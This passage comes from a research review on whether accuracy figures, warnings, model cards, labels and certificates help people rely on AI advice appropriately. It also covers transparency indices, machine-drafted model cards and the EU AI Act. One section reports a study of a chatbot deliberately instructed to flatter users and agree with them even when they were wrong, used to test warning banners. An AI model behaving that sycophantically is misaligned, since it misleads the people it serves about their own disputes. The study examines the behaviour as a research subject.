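Much of the 31% may come from differences in how well the system did on each set rather than from anything people noticed. Suppose everyone gave a trust rating of 70, whatever they saw. People whose set contained 70% right predictions would be perfectly calibrated, while people whose set contained 55% would be 15 points too trusting. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration, although nobody had responded to the cases. In the actual trust ratings, the set explained only 6.4% of the variation,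 and onboarding added 5.4%.

Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. But participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. The reliability score may also have reduced the effect of onboarding, because it gave every group a reason to doubt particular predictions.

### A figure at the start or a cue with each answer

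Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) directly compared general and case-by-case information in *Beyond Predictions*. Their 272 participants judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as age, education and occupation. After ten practice cases, they made 40 judgements, with feedback after each one and a bonus for right answers. The AI system was right on 32 of the 40.

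One group had no AI, a second saw only the AI's predictions, and a third also learned at the start that the AI was right 80% of the time. With each prediction, a fourth group saw the model's confidence, and a fifth saw its accuracy "for similar individuals" beside the overall figure of 80%.

The researchers produced the second kind of cue by training another model to predict where the first model would make mistakes. This other model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and participants saw how often the first model was right for each group. A trustworthiness report might contain this kind of subgroup result, but here the interface finds the relevant result for the user.

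The next table gives each group's average score and how much its odds of following advice differed from those of people who saw only the predictions. The odds are the number of times people followed the advice divided by the number of times they didn't. If someone followed right advice 80% of the time, a 106% increase in the odds would raise that to about 89%. The researchers chose the cases so that the cues were low on four of the AI's eight wrong predictions and misleadingly high on the other four.

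| Information | Score | Right advice | Wrong advice, low cue | Wrong advice, high cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | – | – | – |
| "80% accurate" at the start | 79.6% | +32% | +38% | +31% |
| Confidence for each case | 82.5% | +106% | −39% | +179% |
| Accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | +123% | −45% | +88% |

The group that heard only the 80% figure saw no cues, so its last two columns show how it responded to the same wrong predictions. It followed both right and wrong advice more often, by about the same proportion, although the increases for wrong advice could be due to chance. The general warning in the analyst's invented example also affected right and wrong advice about equally, but it made people follow advice less often.

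The cues for each case led participants to follow right advice more often, and to follow wrong advice less often when the cue was low. But participants were much more likely to follow wrong advice when the cue was misleadingly high. These last two effects roughly cancelled out over the eight wrong predictions, so scores improved mostly because participants followed more of the right advice.

That improvement was small. People who saw the model's confidence got about 33 of 40 right, while someone who always followed the AI would have got 32. Both groups with cues did significantly better than people without AI. The gap of about 3 points between the confidence group and the group that heard the 80% figure is less certain, because it is less than twice the typical standard error. Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing people the AI's accuracy for similar people led to slightly better calibration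 than showing its confidence, but that difference was not significant either.

### Traffic lights for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of giving cues to physicians. The 72 physicians, all with training in AI, worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

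Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw a "nudge" with two parts. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical benchmark, which was the same for every case. The second was a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating determined the color of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but less than 100%, and green only at 100%.

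Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored each answer on the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Qazi and colleagues found that the nudge raised the average score by 7.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit is probably real, but it could be very small or quite large.

The trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, since a general figure had so little effect in the income experiment. A trial that showed the benchmark figure to one group and the light to another would test this.

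The combined score also doesn't separate responses to correct and incorrect recommendations. The physicians may have become better at spotting errors, or the lights may have prompted them to reason more carefully about every case. Separate scores for the three correct recommendations would show whether the nudge also made physicians reject good advice.

The lights might work less well in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and these may be easier for other models to detect than the errors ChatGPT makes by itself. If the three models share a false belief, they could all be fully confident in a wrong recommendation and give it a green light. The income experiment shows how harmful that could be. Errors would also presumably be rarer in practice than in this trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong, so a larger share of the warnings would probably be false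 alarms.

General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect physicians from bad AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes an earlier trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with errors scored significantly lower than those given correct suggestions. The course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

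### Whether people know which answers to doubt

The difference between these results depends largely on whether the information distinguishes one answer from another. An overall accuracy figure doesn't do this. The warning about rotated and blurred images doesn't either, because a user who sees only one version of an image can't tell whether a small change would have altered the prediction.

General information is more useful for choosing between systems, because an accuracy figure can distinguish one system from another even if it applies equally to all of a system's answers. This explains how accuracy labels could help Erlei and colleagues' participants while the 80% figure barely helped Behzad and colleagues' participants.

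A description of weak subgroups falls between the two, because it helps only if the user remembers it and recognises the cases it covers. In the invented example, the note on limits raised the analyst's total from 78 correct answers to about 87. If she remembered the note on only half the questions, she would get about 82 right. An interface that showed the note beside the relevant answers could recover the other five. Cabrera et al. and Behzad et al. both showed notes this way, but neither compared it with giving people the same subgroup information once at the start. That comparison would be very useful to writers of trustworthiness reports.

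Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping warnings short and limiting them to common or serious failures, because people start to ignore constant alerts. Differences between the tasks also help explain why warnings work in some experiments and not in others.

### What people can do with a warning

Cabrera and colleagues' warnings worked best on pictures of two similar woodpeckers. People who had the AI without warnings did worse on these pictures than people with no AI, and the warnings removed this harm. The researchers warned participants that the model often confused the two species, which also suggested what the right answer might be.

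In the review task, the warnings made no significant difference on the reviews where they appeared. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But the question had only two answers, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared, and followed it otherwise, would have got 26 of the 30 reviews (87%) right. Participants' average accuracy was below the AI's 73%.

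The improvement in the review task came mainly from the 20 reviews without warnings, where people relied on the AI more. When some answers carry warnings, users may take the lack of one as a sign that an answer is safe. This helps if the developer has found most of the system's weaknesses, but it could be dangerous if many remain unknown.

The benefit of telling people about a system's accuracy and limits also depends on how well they do alone. In the satellite task, people were right about 90% of the time without AI, so even good warnings about a system that was right 73% of the time could improve their decisions only slightly. In the income task, people and the AI were about equally accurate, so changing how often people followed the AI could make little difference unless they also became better at choosing when to follow it.

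### Feedback and incentives

People can learn how accurate a system is by watching it work, but only if they find out which answers were right. In a second experiment by Yin and colleagues, with 757 people, some participants learned halfway through that the model had been right only 55% of the time. After that, whether they had originally read that its accuracy was 60% or 90% made no detectable difference. A bad or misleadingly good first impression from a report can therefore fade if the user gets clear feedback.

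Feedback helped Erlei and colleagues' participants much less, although they received it after every decision. They overestimated the number of poor systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates did not improve significantly over time. Their task was harder because the pool changed every round and each result covered only one of ten systems, whereas Yin and colleagues gave people a summary of 20 results for a single model. An agency could likewise send the analyst a monthly count of the system's right and wrong answers on questions that someone has checked.

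Early experience can also mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have contributed to these drops, but the study can't show how much because it had no group that saw errors from the beginning.

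Payment doesn't seem to explain the differences. Yin and colleagues paid some participants an extra 10 cents for each right answer and found no significant effect on how often they followed the model. Erlei and colleagues' participants also earned money for right answers but passed up a system that was right 90% of the time. These sums were tiny, though. An analyst whose mistake could affect an international dispute might check far more carefully, or refuse to delegate at all because she would have to answer for the result.

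## Experiments with cards, labels and certificates

Users usually get accuracy figures and warnings as part of a card, a label or a certificate. Researchers have run many experiments on these formats but often measure something other than whether people rely on the right answers.

| What researchers measure | How they measure it | What it can show about calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | People use the information in a task, or say whether they understand it | Whether calibration is possible, but not whether it happens |
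| Stated trust | People rate how much they trust the system | Something, if the system's quality also varies |
| Willingness to adopt | People say whether they would use or buy the system | Something, if the system's quality also varies |
| Reliance | People act on the system's output | A lot, if the researchers know which output is right |

None of the experiments below recorded how often people followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones, so their evidence on calibration is indirect.

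### Cards and longer reports

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a one-page card with a full report on the same system. The card covers the system's purpose, benefits, risks, data and accuracy, and where to complain. The participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public.

Each person read about two imaginary supermarket systems, one a checkout that recognises faces and the other a car park camera that reads number plates. They had the card for one system and the report for the other, and they wrote an email for or against each system.

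| Report → card | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality (1 to 5) | 2.17 → 3.53 | 2.31 → 3.59 | 1.91 → 2.92 |
| Time to read and write | 7 min 40 s → 6 min 5 s | 9 min 55 s → 7 min 24 s | 6 min 34 s → 5 min 26 s |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 59 → 67 | 58 → 69 | 49 → 63 |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

All three groups finished sooner and wrote better emails with the card. Members of the public who had the card scored higher than developers who had the report.

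Two of the researchers scored the emails without knowing which document the writer had used. They gave high marks for a clear recommendation supported by varied arguments about risks, benefits and ways to reduce the risks. The card has sections on these subjects, so a writer could score well by following them in order. The score didn't depend on whether the recommendation was right, so someone whom the card had persuaded to support a harmful system could have scored 5. The experiment is good evidence that people can find and use information on a card, but it doesn't show that they reach better judgements about the system.

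The study also can't separate the effect of length from the effect of layout, because the card was both shorter and better organised. Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that compared short and long versions of a model card. Non-experts found the long version harder to understand, but the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Some people in the newer study were also uneasy about the card's brevity, including a developer who suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture".

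### Risk reports and the choice of a model

In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) asked people to make a decision using a risk report. The RiskRAG software drafts the report from the cards of similar models and records of real incidents, links each risk to particular uses, and suggests ways to reduce it. In a preliminary study with 50 developers, 74% preferred its report to the risk section of the model's own card. The developers rated it about a point higher out of five for covering many risks and for offering clear ways to reduce them, but not significantly higher for ease of understanding.

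The main study had 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. Each chose between two models for a job such as subtitling broadcasts, and explained the choice. They then read about a real failure in that kind of work, together with risk information on both models, and chose again. Developers and designers gave significantly better explanations after reading RiskRAG's reports than after reading ordinary model cards. The improvement among media professionals could be due to chance.

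Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their ability to choose. Rao and colleagues link this to more careful thinking, and report that confidence fell further with RiskRAG than with ordinary cards, though that difference was not significant. The story about a failure, which in one case described a model labelling a Black couple as gorillas, could have lowered confidence by itself.

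The researchers deliberately paired models of similar quality, so there was no right choice and some hesitation was reasonable. To find out whether the reports improve calibration, they would also need to test pairs in which one model was clearly worse for the job, and check whether people then chose the better one with more confidence.

### Labels on a medical device

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, 2026) studied which items on a label make patients trust a device. The 340 US participants compared 16 pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. For each pair, they chose the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. The table shows how many percentage points each item changed the chance of choosing a device.

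| Change to the label | Trust | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Adds regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High instead of low performance | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Adds oversight by a health care provider | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Adds the benefit over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing is opt-in instead of opt-out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Adds endorsement by experts | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| External instead of internal validation | +2.8 | +3.6 |
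| Proactive instead of reactive safety checks | +0.1 | +0.7 |

The effects of the safety checks were not significant. All the others were.

Accurate performance figures would lower trust in a poor device, since patients trusted the device less when its performance was low. The experiment doesn't show whether information about approval, oversight, endorsement or added value would do the same, because Zhu compared favourable statements about these items with no statement at all. No label said that a regulator had rejected the device or that it was no better than usual care. Patients would probably have reacted badly to either statement, but a manufacturer has little reason to print one voluntarily.

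Favourable information on a label can also outweigh poor performance. If the effects are additive, a poorly performing device with regulatory approval would gain slightly more trust than a well-performing device whose label doesn't mention approval (19.3 points against 16.6). Approval is some evidence of quality, but it doesn't reduce the error rates shown on the label.

In a second experiment, patients rated one label at a time. Regulatory approval on the label lowered the odds of wanting a second opinion by 37%, and oversight by a health care provider lowered them by 25%. Skipping a second opinion may save time if the device is good or the provider checks its results, but it removes a chance to catch an error if the device is poor and nobody checks.

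Performance information also raised trust more among patients who were good at reading health information (22.0 points) than among those who weren't (11.1 points). A label that relies on accuracy figures may therefore be less useful to the second group, who need more help.

Patients' weak response to external validation is a problem for maturity scales, because a TCMM level mostly contains this kind of information, about how thoroughly people have examined a system. External validation means testing a device on data from outside the set used to develop it, which is strong evidence that its accuracy figures will hold up elsewhere. Zhu suggests that patients found such procedures too abstract, or that the wording of both versions was reassuring enough.

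### Labels that can give bad news

Pfeuffer, a psychologist, tested a label that could show low quality as well as high. People saw imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with a traffic-light label rating how trustworthy their AI was. When the rating was higher, people trusted and accepted the products more, had stronger intentions to use them, and thought they were worth more money.

Pfeuffer, in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, found a similar pattern with graphical and written labels for data security and privacy. People trusted products more, and felt less anxious about them, when the label showed a higher level.

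These experiments show that trust varies with the level on the label, which makes them more relevant to calibration than tests of a seal that a product either has or lacks. But if an assessor wrongly gives a bad product a green light, people will presumably trust it too much.

### Mixed results for certificates

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people and a representative survey of 302 people in Switzerland. Certification labels raised trust and willingness to use AI in both low-stakes uses, such as music recommendations, and high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis. The effect was stronger for high-stakes uses.

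*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the issuing organisation. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but understood these least.

The word "trustworthy" doesn't seem to have much effect by itself. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for driving assistance that used one word or the other. The wording made no significant difference to 11 of 13 outcomes, including general trust and intention to use the technology, but people who read "trustworthy" rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent. If the 13 comparisons were independent, at least two would look significant by chance about 14% of the time.

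### A proof and €100,000

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested a much stronger kind of assurance than an ordinary seal. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every possible input. For an automated investment adviser, one such property could be:

for every customer x: RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))

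Here f(x) is the portfolio the system recommends to customer x. The formula means that a customer who dislikes risk always gets a low-risk portfolio. A program called a solver either proves this or finds a customer for whom it fails. Testing can't give the same guarantee, because it covers only some of the possible customers.

The 520 participants in Germany imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and decided how much of it to let an adviser invest. One group was told nothing about the quality of its AI adviser. A second read that TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had certified the AI, and a third read that the AI had been formally proven to work correctly. The fourth had a certified human adviser.

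| | AI, no information | Certified AI | Verified AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Clarity of own mental model (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Trust in the three AI advisers was almost the same, but the median investment was €15,000 higher with the verified AI than with the others. Tausch and colleagues suggest that a seal might influence behaviour without people noticing. If so, trust questionnaires would not detect the effect.

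Chance is a simpler explanation, because the investments did not differ significantly between the three AI advisers, whether the researchers compared averages or ranks. The average was about €4,300 higher for the verified AI than for the AI with no information, only slightly more than the standard error of roughly €3,900. People also tended to enter round numbers, so a few different answers could shift the median by thousands of euros. The money was imaginary, so nobody lost anything by choosing carelessly.

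The AI advisers differed significantly only in how well people thought they understood them. Nobody tested whether people actually understood the verified AI any better. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence much more than their understanding.

Even a real increase in investment wouldn't show better calibration, because a proof that the adviser respects a customer's attitude to risk doesn't show that its investments will make money. People may not notice the difference. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study of a seal for shopping websites. The seal covered business and security practices, but it raised people's expectations of the products.

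At the end, participants learned how their investment had done over five imaginary years. Half read that it had gained 10% a year and half that it had lost 3% a year. The investment result had a far larger effect than any certificate. On average, participants rated the adviser's dependability 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, although they had read that the market was partly responsible. One investment result is weak evidence of an adviser's quality, so a user's early experience could easily outweigh a certificate that is much better evidence.

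### Warnings about flattery

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on a deliberately sycophantic chatbot, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real dispute from their own life. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

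One group saw no warning. The others saw a banner above the chat for the whole conversation:

- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A warning that the chatbot may agree with users and validate them even when they are wrong.
- The same warning, plus a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect on any measure. With the other two, people trusted the chatbot slightly less, thought it slightly less objective and were slightly less likely to use it again. The largest effect was a drop of 0.18 standard deviations in moral trust. With an effect of that size, a random person who saw the warning would report less trust than a random person who saw none about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning did nothing.

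No banner reliably changed how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change what people think of a system without reducing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection.

The evidence for a gap between people's opinion of the chatbot and its influence on them is weaker than this suggests. The strongest warning lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and people's belief that they were right by 0.09, which wasn't. The two effects are almost the same size, and the 95% interval for the second runs from a drop of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02, so a small benefit is still possible. It is safer to conclude that the warnings had small effects at best on both.

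The experiment also can't show whether a warning makes people more discerning. The chatbot sided with every participant, and some of them were presumably in the right. A good warning would make people who were wrong reconsider without making the others doubt themselves. To test this, the researchers would need an independent judgement of who was right in each dispute.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several reasons why the warnings did so little. The chatbot may influence people by making them feel understood, and the warnings didn't change that feeling. People may also accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. Or a warning may make people feel that they understand the system, which leads them to rely on it more. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing the chatbot's behaviour as well as warning users, for example by having it ask questions before it takes a side.

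### Length and layers

The card experiment supports giving most readers a short document first, but some will need the details. Bogucka and colleagues put a QR code linking to the full report on the card, so a member of the public can stop after one page and a compliance expert can read on.

In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people, mostly practitioners, labels for AI models in the style of EU energy labels. Interviewees liked how quickly they could read the labels, and one compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine. But several didn't understand the measures, and one suggested adding a second page to explain them.

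Many people won't open the second layer of a report, so anything that should change a user's decision has to be in the first. A developer can save the details of its test method for the full report, but the analyst needs to see on the first page that the system is weak on rare reactors.

The first layer also influences what people pay attention to. Fischer and colleagues' interviewees talked more about energy use after seeing it on a label. A label that shows energy use but not accuracy on the user's own task may direct attention to the less important of the two.

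### Letter grades and prose

Letters and colours are quick to read but easy to misinterpret. Fischer and colleagues' interviewees were often confused about how the separate measures combined into an overall grade. One asked what green meant for him. Another thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely made things up, but on this label it meant resistance to deliberately altered inputs.

Bogucka and colleagues first used single letters for the EU's risk classes, such as H for high risk. They judged these too vague and replaced them with longer abbreviations and a short explanation of each class.

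Prose can include the reason for a grade and advice on what to do about it, but it takes longer to read and makes systems harder to compare. Some people in the RiskRAG study preferred the ordinary model cards because the text covered the risks more fully, while others found RiskRAG's coloured table much quicker to use. The best compromise is probably a grade followed by one plain sentence, though none of these studies tested whether that combination improves reliance.

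Bogucka and colleagues cite evidence that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand risks expressed as frequencies, such as "3 out of 10", better than risks expressed as percentages.

### Placement

A person choosing a system needs to see the label before she signs up or pays. For someone already using the system, a label that is always visible isn't enough.

The banner in the chatbot experiment stayed on the screen throughout but was the same for every reply, so it couldn't help people tell a fair comment from flattery. In earlier experiments, the warnings that helped people choose between answers appeared only on particular cases. For flattery, a developer could try showing a note such as "This reply is based only on your side of the dispute" when the chatbot judges who was right. The experiment didn't include such a note, so its effect is unknown.

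### What a five-dimension profile would have to do

A TCMM profile is harder to explain than most of these formats because its levels don't all measure the same kind of thing. Someone who sees "Performance: 3" on its own will probably make the same mistake as the people who thought a seal for business practices was a promise about products.

One advantage of the profile over the labels in Zhu's experiment is that it can't leave out a dimension that would make the system look bad. If nobody has tested a system's robustness, the profile has to show a low level for it. But a user may not know how to act on a level of 1, so the profile also needs to give the main result and some advice. Such a profile might look like this for the invented system that answers questions about reactors.

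| Dimension | Level (of 4) | Main result | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 3 | Right on 906 of 1,000 test questions | Check any figure that your conclusion depends on |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | Right on 60 of 100 questions about rare reactors. Rewording changed 12 of 100 answers | Look up anything about rare reactors elsewhere |
| Transparency | 1 | Outsiders cannot examine the model | Do not treat its explanations as evidence of how it reached an answer |
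| Safety and security | 2 | The developer can read your questions | Do not enter confidential material |
| Usability | 3 | Analysts overlooked the confidence figures in a test, so the developer moved them beside the answers | Read the confidence figure before you use an answer |

The last column turns each level into something the analyst can do.

Researchers could test whether people understand the levels by showing them two systems with the same measured accuracy but different amounts of testing. One might be right on 320 of 400 questions and the other on 16 of 20. Both scored 80%, but the 95% interval is about 76% to 84% for the first and 58% to 92% for the second. Participants would estimate how many of each system's next 100 answers would be right, and give the lowest and highest numbers they thought plausible. Participants who understood the performance level would give a narrower range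 for the system with more testing. Anyone who expected that system to get more answers right would have mistaken thorough testing for high accuracy.

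## Who writes the report, who checks it and how it goes out of date

The sample profile for the reactor system helps the analyst only if its figures were reported honestly and still describe the system she uses. The developer often writes the report because it knows the system best, but it also wants to sell the system.

### Selective disclosure

A developer can mislead people without publishing a false number. Suppose its system answers 75% of nuclear science questions correctly. The developer runs ten tests of 100 questions each and publishes only the best result. The ten scores will differ by chance, and the best will be about 82% on average. The published figure accurately reports one test but overstates the system's accuracy by about 7 points. A developer can also publish only the best result from several versions, settings or groups of users.

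The TCMM's strict rule penalises a missing test, but an assessor can't lower a score for a bad result she doesn't know about. She should at least ask how many tests the developer ran and why it published the ones it did.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately made a more hopeful argument. Suppose four sellers have systems that are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and buyers pay according to the accuracy they expect. If no seller publishes a figure, buyers expect the average, 75%. The sellers of the two best systems can therefore earn more by publishing. Buyers then expect 65% from the two silent sellers, so the seller of the 70% system publishes too. Only the seller of the 60% system stays silent, and buyers can infer its accuracy.

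In general, a seller whose system has accuracy q publishes if

q > E(accuracy | the seller is silent)

The right-hand side is the accuracy that buyers expect from a seller who doesn't publish. As long as these sellers differ in accuracy, the most accurate of them is above their average and has a reason to publish.

The argument fails if buyers can't verify the figures. Any seller can then claim 90%, including the seller of the 60% system. Buyers learn nothing from the claims and go back to expecting 75%, so the honest seller of the 90% system gains nothing from testing it. Buyers learn something from partly reliable claims, but less than from verified figures, as with the accuracy labels in Erlei and colleagues' market experiment.

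Verification also costs money. Suppose an audit costs each seller as much as it would earn from 8 extra points of accuracy. The two best sellers still pay for one, because after the audit they are left with the equivalent of 82 and 72 points, both more than the 65 that buyers expect from a silent seller. The seller of the 70% system would be left with 62, so it stays silent, and buyers can't tell its system from the worst one.

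Buyers must also know that the seller has tested its system, since otherwise a missing result may only mean that nobody ran the test. And they have to notice that the result is missing, which is easier in a fixed format such as the TCMM's.

### What published cards contain

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards, which found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. Developers have released many more models since then, so the analysis is now mainly a historical baseline.

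*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), a smaller study, checked ten model cards against 43 documentation requirements that it compiled mostly from 26 guidelines on AI ethics. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The praised cards together covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the trending ones covered 11.

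All ten cards described the quality of the training or evaluation, and nearly all gave the model's intended uses, but fewer discussed its limits. Only one reported an audit, and none explained how the developer would keep checking the model's accuracy after release. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see cards as marketing tools, which would fit these omissions, but a lack of time or guidance could also explain them. Ten cards are too few to estimate rates precisely, and some of the requirements, such as procedures for liability claims, may belong in other documents.

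*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| What the developer provided | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| A licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
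| A policy on acceptable use | 21.2% |

Nearly every popular model now has a card, so a buyer learns almost nothing from the fact that one exists. The safety sections often contain only a general disclaimer, for example that the model may generate harmful content, without the tests behind it or the conditions in which the model fails. A general warning of this kind made the invented analyst's results worse.

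Chae and colleagues also counted safety-related keywords. The number of keywords depended much more on which company made the model than on how many people downloaded it. A keyword count is a crude measure, because a card can mention bias ten times without reporting any results. Still, the most popular models didn't have fuller cards, which suggests that demand from users wasn't pushing developers to disclose more.

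### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of disclosure by large developers is an annual index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company names its main sources of training data. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

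The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the fall in 2025 may come from a change in the measure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the researchers revised the indicators that year. They also scored some companies for the first time. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

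Companies tended to report results for their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so an analyst can't tell how much of a high benchmark score comes from memorized answers.

The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses. On questions about data, computing and other inputs, companies that sell to businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This fits the economic argument, because a corporate buyer can ask for evidence, have experts check it and refuse to sign without it, while a person choosing a chatbot can do little of this. But only four of the companies focus on business customers, and they differ from the others in many other ways, so the comparison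 is weak evidence that pressure from buyers caused the higher scores.

The Index measures only whether a company discloses something, so a company could earn a point by publishing a terrible result. Like the maturity scores for companies, the Index cannot replace a test of one system on one task.

### Documentation and reuse

If good cards help people, models with better cards might get more use. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) looked for this pattern on Hugging Face in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*. They measured a card's quality by how many words it shared with a draft template for AI documentation, and a model's reuse by its downloads.

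| Sample | Models | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the download ranking | 16 | 0.31 |
| Drawn from several bands of popularity | 92 | 0.33 |
| The most popular models | 39 | −0.04 |

With 16 models, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.22 to 0.70, so it could easily be due to chance. The interval for the second is about 0.13 to 0.50, so that association is probably real. The lack of an association among the most popular models agrees with what Chae and colleagues found in their 500 models.

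Even a real correlation wouldn't show that cards help users. A large company can afford both to build a good model and to hire someone to write about it, so its models may have more downloads and longer cards without one causing the other. Developers may also improve a card after a model becomes popular. A longer card shares more words with the template because it has more words, whether or not they are true or useful.

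The word counts look unreliable. Bajcsy and Keyrouz list 28 words from the template as never appearing in about 1.6 million documentation files. The list includes words as common as "number", "available" and "describe", so a processing error seems the likely explanation.

Downloads also don't show whether a model card helps people make good decisions, because someone may download a model, ignore its card and accept every mistake the model makes. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign better and worse cards to the same models, then measure which answers people accept.

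### Cards that language models write

Many developers skip documentation because it takes time. A language model can draft a card in minutes from files that already accompany a model, such as its research paper and configuration settings.

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, used a language model to generate cards for 48 popular models that already had long ones. Two other language models checked each section against the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements. These checks found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards, and one to three faulty sections, out of as many as 34, in each of the other 22.

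About 60% of the errors were mismatches with a cited source, such as the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% or so were guesses that no source supported. In one case, the drafting model inferred that another model specialised in a language because of its name. Most of the rest were faulty citations, some caused by contradictions between the developer's files. For example, the input to a speech recognition model had 80 frequency channels according to the paper but 128 according to the configuration file.

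Machine-written cards are weaker on the information that users most need for calibration. The section on caveats was blank in 12 of the 48 machine-written cards, but in only 3 of the originals. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested ten language models on 2,541 papers. Even the best model left out 21% of the expected fields. The models filled in more than 70% of the fields on basic details and performance, but less than half of those on ethics and maintenance. Papers often contain little about these subjects for a model to draw on. Zhang and colleagues advise treating the results as drafts for a person to review.

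These studies also counted a statement as correct if it matched the developer's files, whether or not it was true. If a paper reports 95% accuracy because the test questions were in the training data, a card that repeats the 95% passes the check. A better language model won't fix this, because the evidence isn't in the files and somebody has to run the system on new questions to get it.

A drafting tool can still make a human reviewer's work easier by putting every card in the same order, listing the blanks and pointing out contradictions, such as 80 channels in one place and 128 in another. The main danger is that readers may mistake fluent text in the standard format for the result of an examination. A report should therefore state which parts a language model drafted and which results a person checked.

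### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to tell their customers about a system's performance. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions to deployers, which are the organisations that use it. The 2024 text requires these to cover:

- the system's intended purpose
- its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the circumstances that could affect them
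- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people
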